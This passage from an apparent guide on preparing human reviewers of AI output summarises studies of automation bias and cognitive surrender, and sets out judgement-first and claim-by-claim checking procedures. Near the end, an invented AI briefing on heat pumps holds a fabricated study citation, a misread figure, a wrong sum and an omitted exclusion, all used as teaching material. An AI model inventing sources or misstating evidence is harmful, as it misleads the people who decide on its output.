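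| Clinical experience | Number | Correct without AI | Correct with the wrong suggestion | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% | 20 |

The most experienced doctors finished with the highest accuracy because they started with the highest, not because their accuracy fell less. Three photographs are too few to rank the groups by how far their accuracy fell. Hedman and colleagues' own measure counts only people who had been right without AI. By that measure, the most experienced doctors abandoned just under half of their right answers, while doctors with up to five years' experience abandoned just over half.

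The Swedish figures also show that comparing accuracy with right and wrong suggestions can overstate the AI's effect. Participants were right 83 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 25 per cent of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 58 points, which is close to the gap among the inexperienced radiologists. The suggestions accounted for only 32 of those points, because right ones raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong ones lowered it by 16. The other 26 points arose because the three photographs with wrong suggestions were harder to begin with.

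The participants gave 777 answers to those three photographs with the AI's suggestion in view, and 585 were wrong. In 411 of those cases, the same person had also been wrong without AI. Only 174 of the wrong answers replaced a right one. If other work follows this pattern, much of what looks like deference is a lack of subject knowledge, which warning people about AI won't fix.

Deference was still a problem, because participants gave way to the AI about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When a participant's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, the participant switched to the AI's 51 per cent of the time. When the first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong, the participant ended up with a wrong answer 54 per cent of the time. Some of these changes were just inconsistency, since participants also abandoned 9 per cent of the right answers that the AI agreed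 with.

Wrong AI estimates affected advanced trainees much less than early-stage trainees in a study of breast imaging. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Early-stage residents made the right recommendation for the patient 77.3 per cent of the time when the estimate was right, but 45.3 per cent when it was wrong. For advanced residents, the figure barely changed, from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent. Advanced residents also recognised the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of one out of five, compared with five for correct estimates.

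There were only ten residents in each group, and they read reports, not images. The wrong estimates were far off, by at least 33 percentage points. All the advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast radiology, so the study can't separate the effect of that rotation from the effect of their additional years. But the contrast with the Swedish doctors makes sense, because the advanced residents knew how to handle these cases, while even the most experienced Swedish doctors had been right on only 56 per cent of the misleading photographs without AI. Experience probably protects people best where it has taught them to recognise the right answer with confidence.

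Other studies support a limited benefit from expertise. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring examples with an AI's help. When the AI gave only its verdict and that verdict was wrong, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the public 75.5 per cent. When the AI added only written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed reliably. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians diagnosed correctly 62.5 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 40.0 per cent when it was wrong. Clinicians who had completed their training differed from those who had not in how much they relied on the AI, but clinicians' confidence did not track the AI's accuracy.

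In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a real AI model that was wrong on nine of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. Its feedback generally improved the accuracy of the 94 radiographers and students who took part, but not when the AI was wrong. It also did not help students with examinations that showed an abnormality. Each participant saw only three examinations, so the study is better evidence about the group than about any individual.

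Experienced people can also overlook what the AI doesn't flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the readers were professionals doing a familiar task.

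An organisation choosing reviewers should prefer people who know the subject, but it shouldn't assume that a senior person will catch the AI's mistakes. It can directly test how well candidates catch mistakes. Years of service, job titles and personality are only indirect signs of this skill.

### Whether a course in AI protects reviewers

The best-known trial of reviewers who had taken such a course ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically, which is roughly what an employer would want from a general course.

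The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions to which the researchers had added errors in three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the recommendations, but about 70 per cent of the physicians did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed set also reduced the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5 to 76.1 per cent. These averages appear to include the three cases without planted errors and the physicians who never consulted ChatGPT. If so, reading a wrong recommendation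 probably lowered a physician's score on that case by more than 14 points.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented almost half of the loss. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only ten, it made things worse. That last possibility can't be ruled out, since consultants given an introduction to prompt writing did no better on the misleading brand task than those without one, and may have done worse. The trial does show that 20 hours of general training did not make these physicians safe.

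*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes another trial, with 72 physicians, which tested a prompt meant to make them more careful. All of them had AI training, so this trial doesn't compare trained and untrained physicians either.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students pretended to be clinicians and looked for an invented disease in pictures of tissue. The researchers told some of them that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, told others that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and gave the rest no information. Students who were warned about the errors adopted less of the AI's bias. First-year students looking at coloured cells are very different from professional reviewers, but giving a warning takes very little effort.

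*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of older research, is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But training could still reduce the bias without preventing it entirely, and there is some evidence that one type does.

### Practice on the system's failures

In this type of training, people work with the system while it fails and find out what they missed. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested it with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

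All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of practice, half of them worked with an aid that detected all ten faults. The other half worked with an aid that missed two of the ten, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter gave them feedback on what they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80 per cent missed that fault, compared with 18.2 per cent of those who had practised with silent failures. The next time the aid failed to report a fault, the figures were 22.2 and 18.2 per cent. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in practice, but it is much better to learn this in a simulator than in a hospital or a bank.

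The aid reported the last fault in the test but gave a false diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair, and those who had practised with silent failures did no better than the rest. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Students who had seen false diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

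The practice therefore has to include each kind of failure the reviewer should catch. Practising only on summaries with wrong notice periods should help the purchasing manager from the contract example check what a summary contains, but it probably won't help the manager notice when a summary leaves out a renewal clause.

Looking at the evidence is also not enough. Students who recognised the false diagnosis generally opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings, while those who accepted it opened 49 per cent. But a fifth of those who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong, and still ordered the repair. Feedback after a practice case should therefore explain what the evidence meant, because telling these students to check more carefully would not address their mistake.

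The experiment was small and tested people on the same day they practiced, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts for weeks. It also used a fault-finding aid rather than a language model. Still, it tested an important part of preparation by randomly assigning people either to experience failures or only to be warned about them. The difference between the two groups was large the first time the aid failed silently.

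### Losing the skill of working without AI

Reviewers who use AI every day may gradually become worse at doing the work themselves. They would then be less able to recognise the AI's errors or to take over when it breaks down.

The direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations after. The fall of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

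The fall could have other explanations, such as the season, a longer trend or a change in the patients, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. For example, once a centre has AI, doctors may use it for some patients and not others, so the examinations without AI may no longer be comparable with earlier ones. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have searched less carefully when the tool was off rather than lost any skill. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and, after searching four databases in July and August 2026, found no other study that measured such a loss directly. One person selected the studies, and the selection was not exhaustive, but a finding from three months in one country clearly needs repeating.

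The possible loss of skill also has to be weighed against the tool's benefit. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8 per cent of colonoscopies with AI support, compared with 40.4 per cent without it. If the AI is always available, patients may gain more from it than they lose through a decline in doctors' unaided skill. The decline matters when the system is down, and for any growth that the AI doesn't highlight.

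Regular practice without AI seems a sensible precaution, but switching off a useful tool during a real colonoscopy could harm the patient. Doctors could practise on recordings instead. Practice is easier to arrange for office workers, because an insurer can give its claims staff old files and compare their decisions with the known outcomes. Sánchez proposes auditing how well clinicians perform without AI, but says the idea is untested. Nobody has shown that an hour a month with old cases preserves a skill, but the hour may be justified because the organisation would at least learn whether the skill is slipping.

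### A plan for preparing reviewers

The evidence supports some parts of a preparation plan much better than others:

| Step | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample without AI | Find out what the person knows | Indirect: subject knowledge helps, but no trial here selected reviewers this way |
| Briefing on known failures | Explain where this system goes wrong | Weak: a warning helped students in an artificial task |
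| Practice on wrong outputs, with feedback | Teach the person to catch each kind of failure | Some: small simulator experiments, with benefits specific to the failure practised |
| Repeat after a model change | Keep the preparation up to date | None direct: it follows from how specific the practice effect was |

Suppose a travel insurer wants to choose reviewers for an AI that assesses claims. The insurer takes 60 old claims whose correct outcome it knows, 30 that the AI got right and 30 that the AI got wrong, because a random selection would contain too few of the AI's errors to tell candidates apart. The candidates first decide these claims without AI. Some weeks later, they decide a comparable set with the AI's assessments.

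Here are two invented candidates and their results on the 30 claims in each set that the AI got wrong:

| Candidate | Right without AI | Right with the AI's wrong assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Amira | 12 | 10 |
| Ben | 24 | 13 |

Amira and Ben would have looked much alike if the insurer had tested them only with AI. But Amira doesn't know most of the answers, so she needs to learn more about travel insurance. Ben knows twice as many but gives up many of them when the AI disagrees, so he needs practice in handling those disagreements. The insurer should also look at the claims the AI got right, since a candidate who rejects everything would score perfectly on the claims the AI got wrong.

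The briefing should be about the insurer's own system. Whatever a legal duty of AI literacy may require, Ben won't learn from a general course that this AI confuses the booking date with the travel date. A page or two can explain what information the AI receives, what it was designed to predict and which claims it gets wrong, with an error rate for each type of claim and a few real examples. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch also suggests showing users the system's confidence and teaching them how it reasons, though his experiment didn't test either idea.

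Practice should follow soon after the briefing. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then worked with a chatbot built into a practice application. The insurer's practice set should include wrong statements, missing facts and cases where the AI should have raised a concern but didn't. After each case, the reviewer should find out whether they were right and which document would have settled the matter.

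Most of the practice outputs should still be correct. Bahner and colleagues made the aid fail on two faults out of ten, which was enough to change the students' behaviour. In Rainey and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, and trust fell among both students and qualified radiographers. That was reasonable with such a poor model, but a reviewer who learns the same distrust from a practice set with unrealistically many errors may later reject good work.

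When the insurer tests a new model version and finds new kinds of error, it should update the briefing and give the reviewers practice on those errors. Otherwise Ben may keep checking for confused dates long after the AI has stopped confusing them, and miss it when the new version leaves out policy exclusions.

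## Forming a judgement before accepting the AI's

Ben, the invented insurance reviewer, knows his subject but gives up many right answers when the AI disagrees. He needs a way to hold on to his own answer while he considers the AI's. One proposal, called judgement first, is to record one's own answer before seeing the AI's. Knowing how people come to give up right answers helps in judging whether this could help him.

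### How a ready answer replaces reasoning

Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow deliberation. On this account, people start to deliberate when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. An AI's answer is usually complete and confidently worded, so the reader may never feel unsure enough to deliberate.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. The paper contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole. For example, a payroll clerk calculating a departing employee's holiday pay is offloading if she works out which days count, asks an AI to do the multiplication and checks whether the result is plausible. It would be surrender to paste in the employee's file,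 ask what the company owes and copy the figure into the payslip.

Shaw and Nave point out that surrendering to a statistically better system may be the best choice in some fields. But an organisation employs a reviewer for the cases in which the system is wrong, and a reviewer who surrenders is only rubber-stamping its output.

Doubting an answer isn't enough, because a reviewer can still use it, or check it and miss the error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and letting it affect the decision. They also cite research that found people busy with a task seldom stop to ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them.

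### Three experiments on cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave tested their idea on 1,372 people in three experiments, including a small online repeat of the first. Each participant answered seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people say that the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents.

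Participants with access to AI could consult GPT-4o in a chat window on the survey page, but they didn't have to use it or follow its advice. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory, 121 of whom had no AI. The others consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Those with AI rated their confidence at 77.0 per cent on average, 11.7 points higher than those without it, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the AI were not reliably less confident.

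The second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery with each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. In both experiments, everyone had access to the AI for all but one of the puzzles. This table shows the share of correct answers:

| Experiment and group | Without AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave a wrong answer |
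|---|---|---|---|
| 1: laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2: no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0%* | 20.4%* |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3%* | 12.1%* |
| 3: no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3: incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

*Only participants who consulted the AI on at least two puzzles.

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the AI's harm, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. More than half of the answers in the group without AI were wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure, but it includes puzzles for which participants never opened the chat. If an unopened chat made no difference, the whole loss came from the 52.8 per cent of puzzles on which they consulted a wrong AI, and accuracy on those fell by about 27 percentage points. So of every 80 wrong answers that people followed,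 roughly 27, or about a third, replaced a right one. This is close to the share among the Swedish doctors who looked at eardrums.

People followed wrong AI answers about as often with a time limit (72.3 per cent) as without one (74.6 per cent), but the limit made them less likely to find the right answer themselves. With 30 seconds per puzzle, 6.2 per cent of consultations with a wrong AI ended in a correct answer, compared with about 18 per cent without the limit. A busy organisation may not notice the problem, because the table also shows that people who were short of time but had a correct AI scored far higher than people who had unlimited time and no AI.

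Incentives with feedback raised the rejection of wrong AI answers from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. They also raised the acceptance of right answers from 87.6 to 92.2 per cent, so participants became more discerning, not just more suspicious. Although these participants were better at the puzzles, they still did about 19 points worse with a wrong AI answer than without AI. The gap was about 12 points for the others. These gaps are approximate because each person did only one puzzle without AI.

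Shaw and Nave always combined the money with the feedback, so we can't tell which one helped. The feedback may have been more important, since it revealed within seconds how unreliable this AI was. A reviewer of loan applications might wait years to learn that a decision was wrong.

Across the three experiments, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong followed its answer 73.2 per cent of the time, which Shaw and Nave class as surrender. In 19.7 per cent of these consultations the person rejected the answer and got the question right, which they class as offloading, and in the remaining 7.1 per cent the person rejected it but was still wrong. These labels go beyond what the experiments measured, because someone who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered. This can happen, since the students with the simulated spacecraft sometimes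 opened every reading they needed and still accepted a false diagnosis.

The participants were also lay people solving short puzzles, with no documents to consult and no professional duty to get the answer right. The AI was wrong about half the time. Most systems used at work are wrong less often, so following them is more reasonable, but reviewers see fewer errors that remind them to be careful. Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the findings have significant implications for anyone who manages people. The findings give managers a good reason to test their own reviewers, but managers can't use them to predict how often an accountant or a nurse will defer to an AI.

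### Who defers most

Shaw and Nave also measured three traits. Participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about their *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. A two-minute test measured *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

| One standard deviation more of | Odds of following the wrong answer, against rejecting it and answering correctly |
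|---|---|
| Trust in AI | multiplied by 4.36 |
| Need for cognition | multiplied by 0.46 |
| Fluid intelligence | multiplied by 0.37 |

A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. Suppose a participant with average scores follows a wrong answer four times for each time they reject it and get the puzzle right. Those odds of 4 to 1 would rise to about 17 to 1 for someone one standard deviation more trusting than average, and fall to about 1.5 to 1 for someone one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence.

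People who are good at unfamiliar problems are also good at puzzles, so the last result may mostly show that people who know the answer are harder to mislead. The finding on need for cognition is less consistent than the pooled figure suggests. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition opened the chat less often, but once they opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting wrong answers.

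An insurer could give candidates these questionnaires, but it would learn more from the work sample with old claims. Trust in AI also isn't a fault if the system is accurate on the kinds of claim the reviewer trusts it with.

### What people report and do in ordinary work

Professionals describe a similar link between trust and effort. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people in a wide range of jobs. The respondents used AI tools at least once a week, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). For each example, they reported whether they had thought critically, how much effort it took, and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves.

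People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more, and they also tended to find that it took more effort with AI, particularly when evaluating and applying an answer. Respondents said they checked to improve their work, avoid bad outcomes or develop their skills. Obstacles included a lack of time and the view that checking was not part of their job. Some did not think to check, or did not know the subject well enough to improve the answer.

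These are people's own accounts, and a survey can't show that confidence in AI causes carelessness. Someone who has used a tool for a hundred routine letters may have good reason to check the next one lightly. Self-confidence also isn't the same as skill, as the experiments with photographs showed. But the obstacles people reported are still useful to know, because a better technique won't help a reviewer who thinks checking is somebody else's job.

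Lee and colleagues found that respondents spent less effort on gathering information and producing drafts, and more on verifying the AI's answers and adapting them to the task. They also point out that a person who uses an AI's text unchanged may still have examined it carefully.

Records of conversations avoid the problems of self-report, although they have others. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed two collections of real conversations with AI assistants. They found 368,644 cases in which an assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. The user asked for support (for example, "Are you sure?") or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of these cases, and carried on without doing either in the rest.

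This scrutiny varied widely. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users raised a question or objection in about 71 per cent of exchanges or more. This group included 14.0 per cent of the conversations about technical help, but only 5.2 per cent of those about writing. A plausible reason is that a faulty computer command produces an error message, whereas users have to spot a faulty paragraph themselves. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but mostly because some conversations contained more questioning overall. Within a conversation, one challenge seems to have made users only slightly more likely, if at all, to challenge later answers.

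The 28.7 per cent does not measure how often users caught errors, because nobody knows which answers were wrong. Users may have checked some answers elsewhere without mentioning it, and asking an assistant whether it is sure is a weak check. Biswas and Lin used an AI model to classify the replies, and one person verified a sample of those it had labelled as questions or objections. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, not from appointed reviewers. The conversations still suggest that visible questioning is the exception when nobody has made it part of the task.

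### Judgement first as a procedure

Judgement first makes it part of the task. A reviewer can follow these steps:

1. Read the case with the AI's output out of sight.
2. Write down an answer, the main reason for it and how sure you are. If a full answer would take too long, list what a right answer must contain.
3. Open the AI's output and mark every difference, including anything that appears in only one of the two.
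4. For each difference that matters, decide which evidence would settle it, and look at that evidence.
5. Record the final decision. If it differs from the first answer, write down the fact that changed your mind.

Suppose Ben reads a claim from a customer who cancelled a holiday because of illness. He writes: "Pay. She fell ill on 3 May and her cancellation cover started when she booked, on 20 April. Fairly sure." He then sees that the AI recommends a refusal because the illness began before the cover did. The two answers disagree about when the cover started, so Ben opens the policy certificate and finds that the AI mistook the travel date, 10 May, for the start date. Without a first answer of his own, he might have found the AI's reason sensible and accepted it.

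On the next claim, Ben is wrong. He has written "pay", but the AI cites an exclusion for illnesses that a doctor diagnosed before the booking, and the medical letter is dated March. Ben checks the letter, rightly changes his decision and names the letter as his reason. If his only reason had been that the AI seemed certain, he should have gone back to the documents or asked a colleague.

The short form of step 2, making a list in advance, is useful for long outputs and helps with omission errors. Before opening the AI's summary of a supplier's contract, the purchasing manager could list notice period, renewal, price increases and limits on liability. If the summary didn't mention renewal, the manager could then easily notice that it was missing.

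The reviewer and the AI can also agree on a wrong answer. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the AI's wrong answer was the one many people would have reached without help. A participant who had written "$1" for the pen and then read "$1" from the AI would have felt confirmed. When a case has a well-known trap, the reviewer should check the reasoning even if the two answers match.

### Whether it works

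Forming a judgement first is one type of *cognitive forcing*, a term from medicine for measures that interrupt a quick decision and make the person think. Doctors have used checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. This table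 shows how often people picked the right ingredient:

| Design | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| AI with a forcing design | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 per cent, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy stayed almost unchanged. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72 to about 67 per cent, which largely offset the gain from rejecting bad advice.

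The three forcing designs did not differ reliably. Deciding first may therefore be no better than a 30-second wait, though a larger experiment might have found a difference. Buçinca and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw the recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested further measures in a later experiment with 400 participants, using GPT-4o. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the contents of jars in two photographs, then saw advice and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time. One group saw the advice unaltered, a second saw it with a reminder to verify the information, a third with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth in a form that argued for an answer without stating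 it.

The next table covers the logic questions on which the advice contradicted the person's first answer:

| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

All three measures reduced overreliance in at least part of the experiment, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Only the reminder reliably improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues suspect that people would stop noticing such a reminder after a while. Blanchard and colleagues, who review this and similar experiments, find the evidence for general warnings weak and mixed. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes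 did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in descriptions of where a particular system fails, which supports briefing reviewers on the system whose output they review.

The row for unaltered advice matters most for forming a judgement first. These people had committed to an answer, and they still switched to wrong advice 56 per cent of the time, so writing an answer down is not enough by itself. They had little reason to defend their answers, though, because they had been right only 36.0 per cent of the time, and guessing would have produced 20 per cent. They also had nothing to check the advice against. Ben knows his subject and has the policy certificate, so steps 4 and 5 should help him more than step 2 alone could help them.

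Everyone in that experiment answered first, so it can't show how much worse they would have done otherwise. Bo and colleagues regard answering first as a form of cognitive forcing, and believe that showing advice together with the question can increase overreliance. Neither experiment tested the full procedure, with its comparison and written reasons, or the shorter version with a list. Both versions are reasonable extensions of the evidence, but an organisation that adopts either should check whether its reviewers catch more errors.

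### What it costs

Thinking first takes time, and people don't always enjoy it. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the AI's suggestion at once. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, all three measures led people to rate the advice as less helpful. People who had to work out the implied answer for the jars also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as those who saw it unaltered. An organisation shouldn't choose a procedure by asking reviewers which they like best, because in the meal experiment the people who liked and trusted their version most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong.

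The benefit may also be unequal. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more than those with a low need when they had to decide both what to remove and what to add. For finding the ingredient to remove, people with a low need for cognition gained almost as much.

Rejecting right answers is the drawback that is easiest to miss in experiments, because they often use an AI that is wrong half the time. Suppose people disagree with the AI on 100 logic questions, and its advice is right on 50 of them. At the rates in the table, people would correctly follow or reject the advice in 55 cases if it was unaltered and in about 60 if the answer was only implied. If the advice were right in 90 cases, they would do better with unaltered advice, responding correctly in about 64 cases compared with 58. People would probably behave differently with a better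 AI, and chance could explain the lower acceptance of right advice. Even so, a measure that makes people more reluctant to follow advice is less useful when the advice is better.

The earlier formula for the value of a review can include all of this except the annoyance. In the first example, where a missed error cost $500, the better reviewer was worth $4.08 per output. Suppose that deciding first adds $2 of working time and raises that reviewer's catch rate from 60 to 75 per cent and the wrongful override rate from 2 to 4 per cent. The value then falls to $3.16 per output. But if a missed error costs $2,000, deciding first raises the value from $40.08 to $48.16. With these invented figures, deciding first is worthwhile once a missed error costs more than about $650.

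An insurer could therefore require reviewers to record their own answer first for every large claim and for a random selection of the small ones. The software should choose the small claims, since Ben might skip some that look easy but aren't. It should also hide the AI's assessment until he has saved his answer.

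## Checking an output against evidence

Ben settled his disagreement with the AI by opening one policy certificate. A longer output can contain dozens of statements, and even a reviewer who formed a judgement before reading it will have no view on most of them. Working in a fixed order helps the reviewer spend time on the statements that matter and remember to look for what is missing.

### The check in order

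1. *Split the output into claims.* A claim is a statement that can be right or wrong by itself. "Sales rose by 12 per cent because of the new shop" contains two.
2. *Mark the claims on which the decision depends.* For each claim, ask whether the decision would change if it were false.
3. *Trace each marked claim to a source that the AI did not write.* Read the passage and check that it supports the claim as worded and applies to this case. Confirm that every cited source exists, even those behind unmarked claims.
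4. *Recompute the figures,* starting from the numbers in the source.
5. *Run what can be run,* such as code, a spreadsheet formula or a link. Try a case with a known answer and then an unusual one.
6. *Look for what is missing.* Read beyond the passage the AI used, search for exceptions, and compare the output with a list of what a right answer must contain.

The experiments described below test parts of this procedure, not the whole.

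Splitting the output into separate claims matters because a text can be almost entirely right and still be unsafe to use. If each of 20 claims has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 67 per cent (0.98^20). About a third of such texts would contain at least one error, though a reader who judged them as a whole would find them very accurate.

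The work involved depends mostly on how many claims the reviewer marks in step 2. A reviewer who marks everything may run out of time before reaching the claim that matters, while one who marks too little may accept that claim unchecked. As a precaution, the reviewer can also check one or two unmarked claims at random, which takes little time.

Many AI systems now search a collection of documents before they answer, and their answers come with references. The references make step 3 easier but don't replace it. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking tool for food scientists and distinguishes three ways such an answer can fail. The AI may misstate the text it found, the search may have found the wrong text, or the collection itself may be wrong or incomplete. In one example, a user asked why spinach was good for gout. The system looked up gout but did not recognise spinach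 as something to search for, and the only sign of this was a missing row in a table.

### A briefing with four faults

Suppose a housing association owns 40 flats in two buildings and wants to replace the gas boilers with heat pumps. The board can spend up to $210,000 and hopes to lower tenants' bills. A member of staff gives an AI system the report on last year's pilot, an installer's quote and the rules of a government grant, and asks for a short briefing. The case is invented, including the sources. The AI writes:

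> Heat pumps cut tenants' heating bills by 30 per cent in our 2025 pilot. A 2024 study by Harlow and Petrie found that nine in ten tenants preferred them to gas. Installation costs $9,000 per flat and the grant covers $4,000 of that, so replacing all 40 boilers would cost us $180,000. Buildings completed before 2010 qualify for the grant, and both of ours are older. The project is within budget and the board should approve it.

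The reviewer counts eight claims and a recommendation. She marks everything except the tenants' preference, because the board would probably go ahead without it.

She then opens the pilot report. Energy use fell by 30 per cent, but bills fell by only 8 per cent, because electricity costs more per unit than gas. The AI had a real source and took the wrong figure from it. The installer's quote and the amount of the grant are correct. She can't find the study by Harlow and Petrie in a library catalogue or through a web search. It may still exist, but the board can't rely on it unless someone can produce a copy.

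Next she recomputes the cost. At $5,000 per flat, the association would pay $200,000 for 40 flats, not $180,000. The project is still within budget.

The briefing contains no code or formulas, but she could try the eligibility form on the grant office's website. If she entered a flat from the larger building, she would get a reassuring yes. She would find the remaining problem only if she also entered a flat from the smaller building.

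Finally, she reads the rest of the grant rules. The sentence about 2010 is there, as the AI reported. Three pages later, a list of exclusions rules out buildings protected for their historic interest. The smaller building, which has 12 flats, is protected. The association would therefore pay $5,000 for each of 28 flats and the full $9,000 for each of the other 12. The total would be $248,000, which is $38,000 over budget.

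| Fault | Step that catches it | Why an easier check would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread pilot report | 3: trace the claim | The report exists and contains the figure of 30 per cent |
| Invented study | 3: confirm that the source exists | The citation looks normal |
| Wrong sum | 4: recompute | $180,000 looks plausible and is within budget |
| Omitted exclusion | 6: look for what is missing; possibly 5 | The sentence on eligibility matches the rules |

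Only the omission puts the project over budget, and no sentence in the briefing points to it. The omission also shows why a reviewer sometimes has to repeat steps. She had calculated the $200,000 correctly but from a wrong assumption, so she had to recalculate the cost after step 6.

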